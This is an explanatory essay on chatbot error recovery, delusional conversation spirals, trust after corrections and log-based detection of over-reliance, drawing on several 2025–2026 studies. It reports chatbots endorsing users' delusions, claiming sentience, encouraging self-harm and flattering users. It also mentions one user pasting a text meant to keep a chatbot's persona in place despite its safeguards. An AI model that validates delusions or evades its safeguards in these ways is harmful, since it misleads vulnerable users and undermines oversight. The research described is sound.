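When Nadia told the chatbot in June that the notice period it had given her was wrong, it gave her two more wrong figures, and she had nobody else to ask.

A simple model shows why recovery matters as well as accuracy. Suppose that at each turn a sound conversation has a chance *p* of going wrong, and one that has gone wrong has a chance *r* of getting back on course. Over a long conversation:

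share of turns off course = *p* ÷ (*p* + *r*)

If the chance of error, *p*, is 2% and the chance of recovery, *r*, is 50%, about 4% of turns are off course. If *r* is only 5%, the share is 29%. Halving *p* would then cut the share to 17%, while raising *r* to 20% instead would cut it to 9%. Real conversations are less regular than this, but a test made up of separate single questions can measure only *p*.

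### When a model builds on its own mistake

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models perform when a user supplies the facts gradually. They split each of 600 tasks, including arithmetic, programming and database queries, into pieces. In one task, a boy wants 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. One version gave the model the whole problem at once. In the other, a second model played a user who first asked only how long the boy would need, then added one fact per message.

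The researchers ran each version ten times on 15 models. Every model did worse on every task when the facts came gradually, by 39% on average. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models that got all the facts as a list in one message kept 95% of their original performance.

To separate ability from reliability, Laban and colleagues compared good and bad runs of the same task:

aptitude = score at the 90th percentile of runs

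unreliability = score at the 90th percentile − score at the 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still solve the task, but their success varied far more from one run to the next. They tended to answer before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on that first answer when the missing facts arrived. In the two models the researchers tested for this, splitting a task into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

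Unlike in Nadia's conversation, the simulated user in the experiment never told the model that it was wrong. Each conversation also stopped as soon as the model gave a correct answer, which favoured the models. All 15 models are now old.

Newer models still have the problem, though its size varies. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) adapted the test to questions that require combining several facts and let the models search a collection of documents. Across ten models, some of them from 2026, scores fell by an average of 11.7% and unreliability rose by 47%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the highest scorer, lost 5.4 points out of 100. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, lost only 0.7 points, but its unreliability nearly doubled.

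The fall from 39% to 11.7% doesn't measure progress, because the tasks were different and several of the ten models were old. The causes also partly differed. Averaged over the seven search methods, putting the pieces in a single message lowered performance by about 5.8 points, and spreading them over several messages raised it again by about 0.6. The rewording made searches less successful, but each new message triggered another search, which sometimes found what an earlier one had missed. The models still struggled to combine what they found, since the conversational version of a question scored 11.6 points lower even when searches for both versions found every document needed.

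The size of the loss also depends on the type of work. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found losses in all five models it tested. They were relatively large in database queries and commands to other software, and smallest in summarising. This is a bad sign for agents, which spend much of their time issuing commands.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on medical questions and follow-ups from real patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the first follow-up. Claude Haiku's fell from 72.3 to 47.3 by the second follow-up. Some follow-ups may be harder, so we can't attribute all of these drops to earlier mistakes.

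A user can often do better by starting a new conversation than by arguing. On four of Laban and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o scored 59 when it got the facts gradually, 77 when the user repeated them all at the end, and 91 when it got them together in a new conversation. Handa and Azad also found that repeating earlier information recovered some or all of the loss, depending on the search method. But Nadia would first have to realise that the conversation had gone wrong.

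### Safeguards in long conversations

A model's safety training can weaken in the same way. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its own rules. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, based on its own test and definition of a good reply.

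*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is a later, independent study of long conversations that went badly wrong. It covers the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and where the model is known, it is mostly GPT-4o. All 19 logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the chatbot was conscious or that the user had discovered faster-than-light travel. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

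The researchers defined 28 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, and had a language model label every message. Its labels matched human ones 78% of the time in a comparison of 560 messages. Two researchers also read every message flagged as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts.

| What the chatbot did | How often |
|---|---|
| Endorsed a delusional belief | 29.4% of its messages |
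| Attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas | 37.5% of its messages |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% of its messages |
| Discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after a user expressed suicidal thoughts | 56.4% of cases |
| Encouraged or enabled self-harm after such thoughts | 9.9% of cases |
| Discouraged violence after a user expressed violent thoughts | 16.7% of cases |

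The first three figures are averages across users. Users endorsed delusions in 15.5% of their messages, about half the chatbots' rate. The paper gives both 17% and 33.3% for how often the chatbot encouraged violence after a user expressed violent thoughts. Users expressed such thoughts in only 82 messages, so either figure represents few cases.

The 28 behaviours the study tracked did not include correcting a false belief, so it can't show how often the chatbots tried to do this. The researchers' summaries of individual logs suggest that the chatbots often failed or never tried. One user came to believe, based on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, that they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Another showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted its claims about AI sentience, and the chatbot dismissed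 this evidence.

Starting a new conversation didn't always help either. One user asked for a text that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into conversation after conversation.

These 19 people are not typical users. Many came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, quotes Moore's conclusion that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" such spirals.

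### What keeps a delusional conversation going

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same set of chats to test whether a chatbot merely echoes a user who would have become deluded anyway. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades over time. The model fitted the chats much better when user and chatbot influenced each other than when only the user influenced the chatbot.

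A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot but lost half its influence in less than one reply. The chatbot's own delusional messages took about two and a half replies to lose half their influence on what it wrote next. New ones often arrived before the influence of earlier ones had faded, so the effects added up. On average, the chatbot's own earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion. For a typical chatbot in the sample, that would raise the chance from about 7% to 19%.

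This resembles what Laban and colleagues saw in arithmetic and programming, where models relied too much on their own earlier answers. But the method shows only which messages tend to come before others, not what causes them. For example, a sleepless week could make a user both more deluded and more likely to steer the chatbot towards the same subject.

### Do newer models get back on course?

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 589 excerpts from these users' chats and had them write the next reply to each. Another model had written the earlier replies, so the test measures how well a model recovers a conversation that has already gone wrong.

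| Model writing the reply | Replies that endorsed delusions, claimed sentience or did something similar |
|---|---|
| Original chatbot, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.20 without reasoning | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

Comparing the models with the original chatbot is misleading because the researchers had picked excerpts in which it behaved badly. Every model looks better by that comparison, and even GPT-4o did much better the second time. The fairer baseline is about 50%, which GPT-5.4 clearly improves on and the Gemini and Grok models do not. GPT-5.4 also discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbot.

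Long histories still made replies worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, failures to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusion-linked replies by about 4 percentage points, even after allowing for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. These results support what OpenAI said in August 2025 and suggest that the problem persisted in models released after the ones it was describing.

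Models do better when they write all of the assistant's replies themselves. In *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 30 invented people in conversations of 16 turns. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% to 61% for four open models. The two studies scored replies differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But prevention may be easier than recovery, because a model that never accepts a delusion has no earlier endorsement of its own to build on.

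Aquilina and colleagues also ran matching conversations in which the invented person was equally distressed but not deluded. All six models recognised distress about equally well in both sets. But some were up to 4.5 times less likely to suggest professional or other help when the distress came with a delusion. A test that only measures whether a model recognises a crisis would miss this difference.

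A reply can also correct and mislead a user at the same time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of GPT-4o and GPT-5, quotes a rater who said GPT-5 had redirected a user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. An automated check for corrections could count that reply as a success. In simulations for *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusional language built up over many turns, but adjusting the replies during the conversation could prevent this.

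### Can a user notice, undo, report and reach a person?

Designers had advice on recovery long before chatbots became popular. Nielsen's usability principles of 1994 called for undo and for error messages that help people recover. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Amershi, Weld and colleagues at Microsoft advised making it easy to dismiss unwanted AI features, and to edit, refine or recover when the AI is wrong.

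That advice suits a suggested word or a film recommendation, where users can see the mistake and ignore it without consequence. A chatbot's wrong answer is harder to spot, and it stays in the model's input even if the user dismisses it. Where a product allows it, editing the original message is often better than replying with a complaint, because editing can remove the wrong answer.

An agent creates a harder problem, because its mistake may already have affected someone else:

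| What the agent did | What undo can restore | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a document | The old version, if the product kept one | Decisions people made from the wrong version |
| Sent an email | Nothing, unless the product held it back for a while first | What the recipient now knows or believes |
| Bought something | The money, if the seller accepts a cancellation | Fees and delay |
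| Served notice on a tenant | The agency can withdraw it or serve a new one | Lost weeks, a dispute and an anxious tenant |

Undo also helps only if the user notices in time:

value of undo = chance of noticing before it expires × loss avoided

Holding an email back for thirty seconds can catch a wrong address or a missing attachment. It would not have helped Nadia, who learned of the mistake only when the tenant complained. If a notice contained an error with a possible loss of £4,000, and the sender had a 1% chance of noticing it within thirty seconds, the delay would be worth £40. Holding the same notice overnight would be worth £3,200 if a colleague reviewed notices the next morning and caught 80% of mistakes.

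It is therefore better to check before taking actions that are hard to reverse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose this for robots in *WSM-Aware HRI*. Their system lists the assumptions behind an instruction, such as that an object is safe to move, and looks for evidence before the robot acts. They tried it on only ten everyday cases, none of which involved a chatbot. Still, before serving a notice, an AI agent could likewise check the agency's files for the type of tenancy and stop if it couldn't find it.

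Reporting an error is usually easier than getting it fixed. A thumbs-down may help the company improve a later model, but it doesn't give Nadia the right notice period. A report would help her only if it led to a correction, or at least to a reply saying whether anyone had looked at it. An agent should also give her a record of what it did, when, and what information it used. Without one, she may not know whom to contact or what to put right.

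Some problems need a person to resolve them. Air Canada's staff could have corrected its chatbot's answer before Jake Moffatt bought his ticket, if he had known to ask. But a general chatbot's support staff can't give legal advice, so the product should refer Nadia to a solicitor or a housing advice service. It could prepare a short summary of the dispute for her to check and send. The summary should leave out the evening chats about her marriage.

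Giving a user in crisis a phone number may not be enough. Many of the people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied were in crisis repeatedly while using a chatbot. The researchers suggest that trained responders could review flagged chats and join the conversation, but the study did not test this. It would reach people who won't call, but strangers would read some of their most private messages, and many of the flags would be false alarms. A product could also alert someone the user chose in advance.

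### Trust after a correction

People can react too strongly to an error or not strongly enough. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. Nadia, who kept asking the same chatbot, did not react strongly enough.

A correction can affect what users believe and how much they trust the product. Sen and Lee (2026) measured the two separately in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*. They recruited 120 people to talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and favourite dishes. Drew then made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants got a correction from Drew, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or a web page.

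| Average on a seven-point scale | Drew corrected itself | Dr. Kerry corrected it | Web page corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief in the false claim | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.61 |
| Drew's trustworthiness | 5.59 | 4.79 | 4.76 |
| Drew's expertise | 5.52 | 4.72 | 4.78 |

All three corrections were about equally effective at correcting the belief itself. Participants trusted Drew more when it had corrected itself, and many took the correction as a sign of honesty. When the correction came from another source, some reinterpreted Drew's friendliness as a way of covering up a lie.

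Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility, but their experiment doesn't quite show that. They did not measure trust before the error or include a group that saw Drew make no errors, so trust may have fallen in all three groups, only less in the self-correction group. The statistics also correspond to 102 people rather than 120. Everyone saw just one error in one short session.

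The researchers had also written Drew's correction in advance. Nadia's chatbot could not reliably detect that its figure was wrong, and its "corrections" were new mistakes. A model that confidently makes a wrong correction could gain the same trust that Drew did.

There is less evidence about what happens after several errors. Sen and Lee cite an experiment with robots in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures. They also cite research in which trust rose above its starting level when people were shown that a robot had improved. These robot studies don't show how quickly people tire of a chatbot's apologies, but they suggest that people eventually give more weight to performance than to words.

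### Should a product try to restore trust?

One participant wrongly concluded from Drew's correction that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". A single conversation doesn't usually change a chatbot's model, so it is just as likely to make the same mistake with the next user. A memory feature may store the correction for this user, but it doesn't improve the model's grasp of tenancy law.

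An apology is therefore poor evidence of future accuracy. Under the earlier rule for estimating error rates, a product with one error in ten checked outputs has an estimated error rate of 17%, while a product with one in a thousand has an estimated rate of 0.2%. Whether or not the products apologised well, a sensible user would become much more careful with the first and hardly change how she used the second.

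Suppose Nadia gets 1,000 outputs a month, of which 50 are wrong, and she usually accepts 45 of the wrong ones. After the dispute she becomes warier. She accepts only 25 wrong outputs, but she rejects 190 correct ones instead of 10. If a warm apology restored her old habits, she would have 200 fewer outputs to redo but would act on 20 more errors. That would be worthwhile for letters about bins, but not for work where acting on an error is more than ten times as bad as redoing an output.

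Restoring trust in all of a product's answers is therefore the wrong aim when its error rate hasn't changed. It would be better to tell Nadia that the chatbot had confused two kinds of tenancy and might do so again, and to tell her where she could check the rule. She could then keep using it for routine letters but stop relying on it for notices. A company has a commercial reason to prefer the warmer message, which is more likely to keep her as a customer.

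Repairing trust may still be worthwhile. People who give up on a chatbot after one mistake may turn to a worse source, and people who accept corrections only from sources they like may otherwise keep a false belief. In Sen and Lee's experiment, people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their minds more when Drew corrected itself, but not when the correction came from Dr. Kerry or a web page. Attachment can therefore help when the chatbot is right, but it may also make the chatbot's next mistake more persuasive.

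### Measuring recovery

Apologies are easy to score, but the scores can be misleading. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (Hill, Owen and Hough, 2026) graded replies on whether they identified the error, reassured the user, explained what had happened and continued the conversation in a suitable tone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 48.9% without special instructions and 76.7% with them. But the study had no human participants, and AI models did the grading. Claude was also told that its answer was wrong whether or not it was, so a reply that politely abandoned a correct answer could score well.

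Tracking what happens to each error is more useful. Suppose a product makes 100 errors in a month. Users notice 40 of them, typically within a day, and get 30 corrected, but 6 of those 30 later return. Twenty users ask to speak to a person, 12 reach one and 8 get their problem solved.

| Measure | Flattering version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | One day, among errors that users noticed | At most 40% of errors noticed by the end of the month |
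| Share of errors corrected | 75% of those noticed | 30% of all errors |
| Repeat of the same error | 6 errors returned | 20% of corrected errors returned |
| Successful hand-off | 60% of those who asked reached a person | 40% of those who asked had their problem solved |

Time to detection is the easiest measure to misread, because the average leaves out errors that nobody has found. The average can look very short for a product whose users notice only the most obvious mistakes. A safer measure is the share of errors found within a fixed period, such as a week, with serious errors counted separately.

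That requires estimating how many errors there were. A company can have experts check a random sample of past answers, or plant known errors in a test with volunteers, as Anthropic did when it showed programmers dangerous commands. Planted errors show whether people notice a mistake and how long they take, but volunteers may be less careful than people whose own money is at stake.

Companies need to measure repeated errors both within a conversation and across users. Within a conversation, a tester can correct the model, talk about something else for twenty messages, and then ask a question that depends on the corrected fact. Across users, the company can ask the model the same question in new conversations after announcing a fix. Both tests are needed because a chatbot can pass the first one when the correction is still in the conversation, but give the wrong notice period to the next letting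 agent who asks.

For hand-offs, the company has to find out what happened after the chat ended. A week later, it could ask the user whether she reached someone, whether that person had the necessary facts, and whether the problem was solved. Some users won't reply, and the company should report their outcomes as unknown rather than count them as successes.

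## What can a company detect in its own conversation logs?

The company's records showed some of what happened to Nadia. From March she hardly edited her drafts, in April she began writing late in the evening, and in June she told the chatbot more than once that its figure was wrong. An analyst who followed accounts for several weeks could look for signals like these, though each could have an innocent explanation.

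| Pattern | Signal over several weeks | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | The user accepts more and more drafts without editing them | The drafts have improved, or she edits them in another program |
| Over-reliance | She stops clicking on the sources the chatbot cites | She looks things up in a separate browser window |
| Misplaced authority | She asks permission for routine decisions ("can I", "may I") | It is a figure of speech or part of a role-play |
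| Emotional over-reliance | Her sessions move late into the night | She works shifts or has a new baby |
| Emotional over-reliance | She says the chatbot has replaced friends or a therapist | She is joking or writing fiction |
| Oversharing | She mentions health, debts or other people's secrets more often | She knows the privacy terms and needs advice that depends on those details |
| Weak recovery | She corrects the same error again and again | She is mistaken herself, or is testing the product |

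A user who never clicks a chatbot's source links may still be checking its answers elsewhere. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) draws on a panel of people who had agreed to share both their web browsing and their chatbot use. It found that some brought earlier browsing into a chat and others moved back and forth between the chatbot and the web. A chatbot company's own logs cover only the chatbot side of that activity.

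Rising use is also weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, the longer they have had it. An analyst should therefore compare a user with others who joined at about the same time.

For oversharing, the most important fact is what the user thought would happen to the information, and the logs don't contain it. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), people can lose privacy when a system keeps or reuses what they disclosed in ways they didn't understand or authorise. A company can see what Nadia typed and what it did with the text, but it has to ask her what she expected.

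Companies also find only the problems they search for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. More recently, OpenAI has described using AI judges to review millions of conversations for faults in its models' behaviour. The judges find problems that users state outright, problems implied by a change of tone, and some that users apparently never noticed. The last group matters most for over-reliance, because a user who misses an error has no reason to complain about it.

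### How Anthropic searched 1.5 million conversations

The first large-scale study of such patterns in ordinary use came out in January 2026, from researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and a group called ACS Research. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from the consumer version of Claude, all from one week in December 2025. (Their lead author is not the Sharma who studied medical disclaimers.)

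The team looked for "disempowerment", which they define as a conversation leaving someone with less accurate beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't fit their own values. A chat seldom shows what a person's values are or what they did next, so the team rated the potential for disempowerment instead. A visit to the doctor also has this potential under their definition, because the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, even though most patients come to no harm.

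The team rated three kinds of potential harm: distorted beliefs, moral judgements handed over to the AI, and personal decisions or actions handed over to it. They also rated four "amplifying factors" that may make harm more likely without being harmful themselves: authority projection, attachment, dependency and vulnerability. The first three closely resemble the patterns in the table above.

The analysis had four stages:

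1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on all seven scales. On the attachment scale, for example, mild means a pleasant routine, moderate means that the AI is standing in for a relationship, and severe means that the user's sense of identity depends on it.
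3. Opus wrote a short description of the behaviour behind each rating.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions into clusters, and a model summarised each cluster without quoting anyone word for word. The researchers could then read about common patterns without opening users' chats.

Weak signals can add up. A single late-night question about a pill would mean very little, but in one cluster people asked Claude before eating, taking medicine or seeking care, often several times a day and at unusual hours, and put off consulting a professional.

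To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on the seven scales, giving 350 comparisons. Opus chose the same level as the human 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Two people picking among four levels at random would come within one level of each other 62.5% of the time, which makes the 96% less impressive. All 50 conversations were in English, and the researchers deliberately included many severe ones. The sample tests whether Opus can tell a serious case from a mild one, but it is too small to show how often Opus wrongly flags an ordinary chat.

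In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the screening model filtered out about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, so the study missed some real cases before the main rating began.

### What the study found

Anthropic's own summary gives the rate of severe cases for each factor. The last column, from the paper, adds the moderate ones.

| Factor | What "severe" means | Severe cases | Moderate or severe conversations |
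|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Acute crisis or danger | 1 in 300 | 31,222 |
| Attachment | Identity bound up with the AI | 1 in 1,200 | 4,150 |
| Dependency | Unable to get through the day without it | 1 in 2,500 | 3,850 |
| Authority projection | Treating it as a master or a god | 1 in 3,900 | 539 |

The figure for authority projection is probably too high. Among the 539 conversations, the most common pattern was users treating Claude as an expert or mentor, but the second most common was users making Claude call *them* "Master", which is the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. Severe cases also outnumbered moderate ones on this scale, unlike on the other three, which suggests that the levels don't describe a steady progression.

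Users who were attached to Claude most often treated it as a substitute therapist, and next most often as a romantic partner. Most of those who depended on it still had some support from other people, but about a quarter had lost or rejected all other support.

The rate of moderate or severe potential for disempowerment varied greatly by subject. For conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the paper gives about 8%, while Anthropic's chart shows about 9.5%. The paper gives roughly 5% each for health and for society and culture. Software development accounted for about 40% of all conversations and had a rate below 1%. A product used mainly for work will therefore look safer on average than a companion app, even if both run on the same model.

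In some conversations that risked distorting beliefs, a user looked for confirmation of a suspicion or a grand idea, Claude supplied it, and the user built on the answer. This was more common than Claude inventing facts, which was rare. In 0.048% of all conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In another 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted. These rates are probably too low, because most people who regret a message don't tell Claude.

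Conversations with more severe amplifying factors more often had potential for disempowerment. That is a reason to monitor these factors, but the same model rated both the factors and the potential for disempowerment from the same text. An emotional conversation could raise all seven ratings, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

### How users rated these conversations, and why the rate rose

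Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the team studied trends using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

Several explanations are possible:

- Conversations about high-risk subjects became more common. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within those subjects.
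- Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time of the sharpest rise. But the rate climbed over several months, where a change in the model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump.
- Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback.
- Better models may have changed what people bother to rate.

A drop in complaints about basic errors could raise the rate even if the number of troubling conversations stayed the same. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 30 with the pattern and 500 complaints about basic errors. If a better model cuts the complaints to 200, the total falls to 700, and the same 30 conversations make up 4.3% of it instead of 3%. Rated conversations also differ from ordinary ones. The screening model kept about 22% of them, compared with 7.35% of the random sample.

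Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with each of the three kinds of potential. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement, and these users often expressed regret. But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, presumably because they still thought Claude was right. A company that relied on ratings would therefore notice some harms only after users had acted, and would miss others.

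Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would correct for this. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected the answers that the reward model scored highest. The selected answers were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest.

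### What single conversations cannot show

The study's rates are per conversation, so they don't show how many people are affected. Suppose a million users average five conversations each in a week, and 1 in 2,500 conversations shows severe dependency. Those 2,000 conversations could come from 2,000 people with one each or from 40 people with fifty each. The first case would call for changing the product for everyone, while the second might call for helping those 40 people.

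One conversation also can't show how a user has changed. Nadia's April chats might be rated as mild attachment and moderate vulnerability, and a woman who rings her sister every day might get the same ratings. No single chat shows that Nadia used to edit her letters, or that she brings the chatbot more of her decisions each month. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

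### OpenAI's estimates

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company's guidelines describe the concern as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Of the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people.

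Most messages from even the flagged users may look ordinary. The two percentages imply that about a fifth of these users' messages showed signs of attachment if they sent an average number of messages, and about 4% if they sent five times the average.

OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis that may change materially as its definitions and methods improve, and says that later measurements may not be comparable. It also warns that small differences in method can change the result a great deal because such conversations are so rare, and that the same person can also count towards its separate estimates for suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. The company did not publish error rates for the classifier behind the estimate, so it is hard to say how far off 0.15% could be.

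*15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a November *New York Times* report on a document that an OpenAI employee gave the newspaper. According to the document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. This figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's earlier 0.15%, because it counts conversations and because most people who ask for advice are not emotionally over-reliant.

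### Why most flags can be wrong

OpenAI compares its detection problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The share of flags that are wrong depends on the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of people with the pattern whom the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of people without the pattern whom it does not flag.

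Suppose 1,500 of a million users show the pattern, which is OpenAI's 0.15%, and the classifier has 90% sensitivity:

| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,985 | about 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 57% |
| Share of all users flagged | 1.13% | 0.23% |

At 99% specificity, a company that simply reported the share of users flagged would overstate the problem more than sevenfold. It can correct for this if it knows the classifier's error rates:

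true prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first column, this gives (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0015, or 0.15%, which is the true figure.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of specificity. If the company assumed 99% but the real specificity were 99.1%, the same number of flags would imply a true prevalence of 0.26%. If it were 98.9%, the true prevalence would be 0.04%. With an error of a tenth of a percentage point in either direction, the number of people affected could be as low as 400 or as high as 2,600. To measure a specificity of 99% that precisely, the company would need to check about 38,000 users who don't show the pattern. Anthropic's 50 hand-labelled conversations were not meant to provide that precision, which is one reason to treat its severe rates as rough.

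Checking the flags takes less work. If reviewers looked at a random 500 of the 11,335 flagged users and confirmed 12%, the company could estimate that between about 1,000 and 1,700 flags were right. This leaves out the people the classifier missed, about 150 in this example. Random checks would be very unlikely to find them, since they make up only about one in 6,600 unflagged users. Reviewers would do better to check users whose scores fell just short of a flag.

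Acting only on users flagged in two separate weeks can also help. If the classifier's mistakes in each week were independent, the company would catch 1,215 of the 1,500 and wrongly flag only about 100 others, so 92% of its flags would be right. But the mistakes often repeat. A novelist writing a love story with the chatbot may set off the same false alarm every week. If a tenth of the first week's false alarms come from users like her, the share of correct flags falls to about 53%.

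How accurate the flags need to be depends on what the company does with them. Flags that are right 12% of the time can still help the company estimate how common a pattern is. But they would be a poor reason to restrict someone's account, because 88% of the people affected would have been flagged by mistake.

### Following the same users

To see reliance grow, an analyst has to link each person's conversations over weeks or months. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) did this for 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, using logs of 812,650 conversations from 2024. Because the logs did not mark anyone's first conversation, the researchers excluded everyone active in the first three months of the data, so the remaining users were probably new. Most people used the product on only a few days, so the researchers sampled separately from users active for 1 to 10 days, 11 to 25 days, and 26 or more days.

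Comparing all of January's users with all of June's would be misleading. Suppose 1,000 people join in January and 50 of them rely heavily on the chatbot. By June, 600 of the others have left, while all 50 have stayed. The share of heavily reliant users rises from 5% to 12.5%, although nobody has become more reliant. Tracking each person over time avoids this mistake, provided the analyst also records who left.

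A company that tracks only users' enthusiasm for AI might expect their dependence on it to fall when it is rising. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people rated their own dependence on AI three times over more than a year, on a scale from 5 to 20. Their average score rose from 6.01 to 6.87, while both their positive and negative attitudes to AI weakened. But the scores were still near the bottom of the scale, and the study can't show that using AI caused the rise.

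*Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) lists three obstacles to such a conclusion. Circumstances can change along with use, as when Nadia's separation gave her more to talk about and fewer people to talk to. Causation can run both ways, since a lonely person may chat more and become lonelier as a result. People may also stop using the product because of what it did to them. The paper adds that reliance and autonomy are separate, so a record of frequent use doesn't show whether someone still makes her own decisions.

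### Holding out a comparison group

A company can deal with many of these problems by choosing users at random and withholding a new feature from them for several months. This is a longer version of the A/B test that OpenAI ran before its April 2025 update, with harm as one of the outcomes. The effect of the feature is then:

effect = change among users who have it − change among users who don't

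Suppose a company gives memory to one group of users but not to another. The share of users chatting after midnight rises from 4% to 6% in the group with memory, and from 4% to 5.5% in the group without it. Memory accounts for half a percentage point of the increase, and the rest would have happened anyway, perhaps because of exams or summer holidays. The company should count everyone it originally assigned to each group, including people who stopped using the product, or the groups will no longer be comparable.

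In the MIT and OpenAI trial that Shi and colleagues discuss, the people given practical topics were a comparison group of this kind. A similar experiment on a live product needs detailed records. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) linked each user's experimental group to their earlier use, login method, timed activity and full transcripts. It covered 9,586 users, who averaged 1.7 sessions each, with a new session counted after a 30-minute gap. These data can show how people react to a chatbot's personality, but 1.7 sessions is too little use for most habits to form.

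Detecting a change in a rare harm requires very large groups of users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.20% of users, a company would need about 110,000 people in each group, even with a perfect classifier. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it would need about 900,000, because false positives would outnumber real cases. ChatGPT has enough users for this, but a small companion app does not and would have to measure something more common, such as how often users edit drafts or how many chat late at night.

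Withholding a feature can also be wrong. If the company has good reason to think a new safeguard will protect people in crisis, it shouldn't keep the safeguard from some of them for months to get a clearer result. It could instead release the safeguard to randomly chosen groups a few days apart, which allows a short comparison and leaves nobody without it for long.

### The privacy cost

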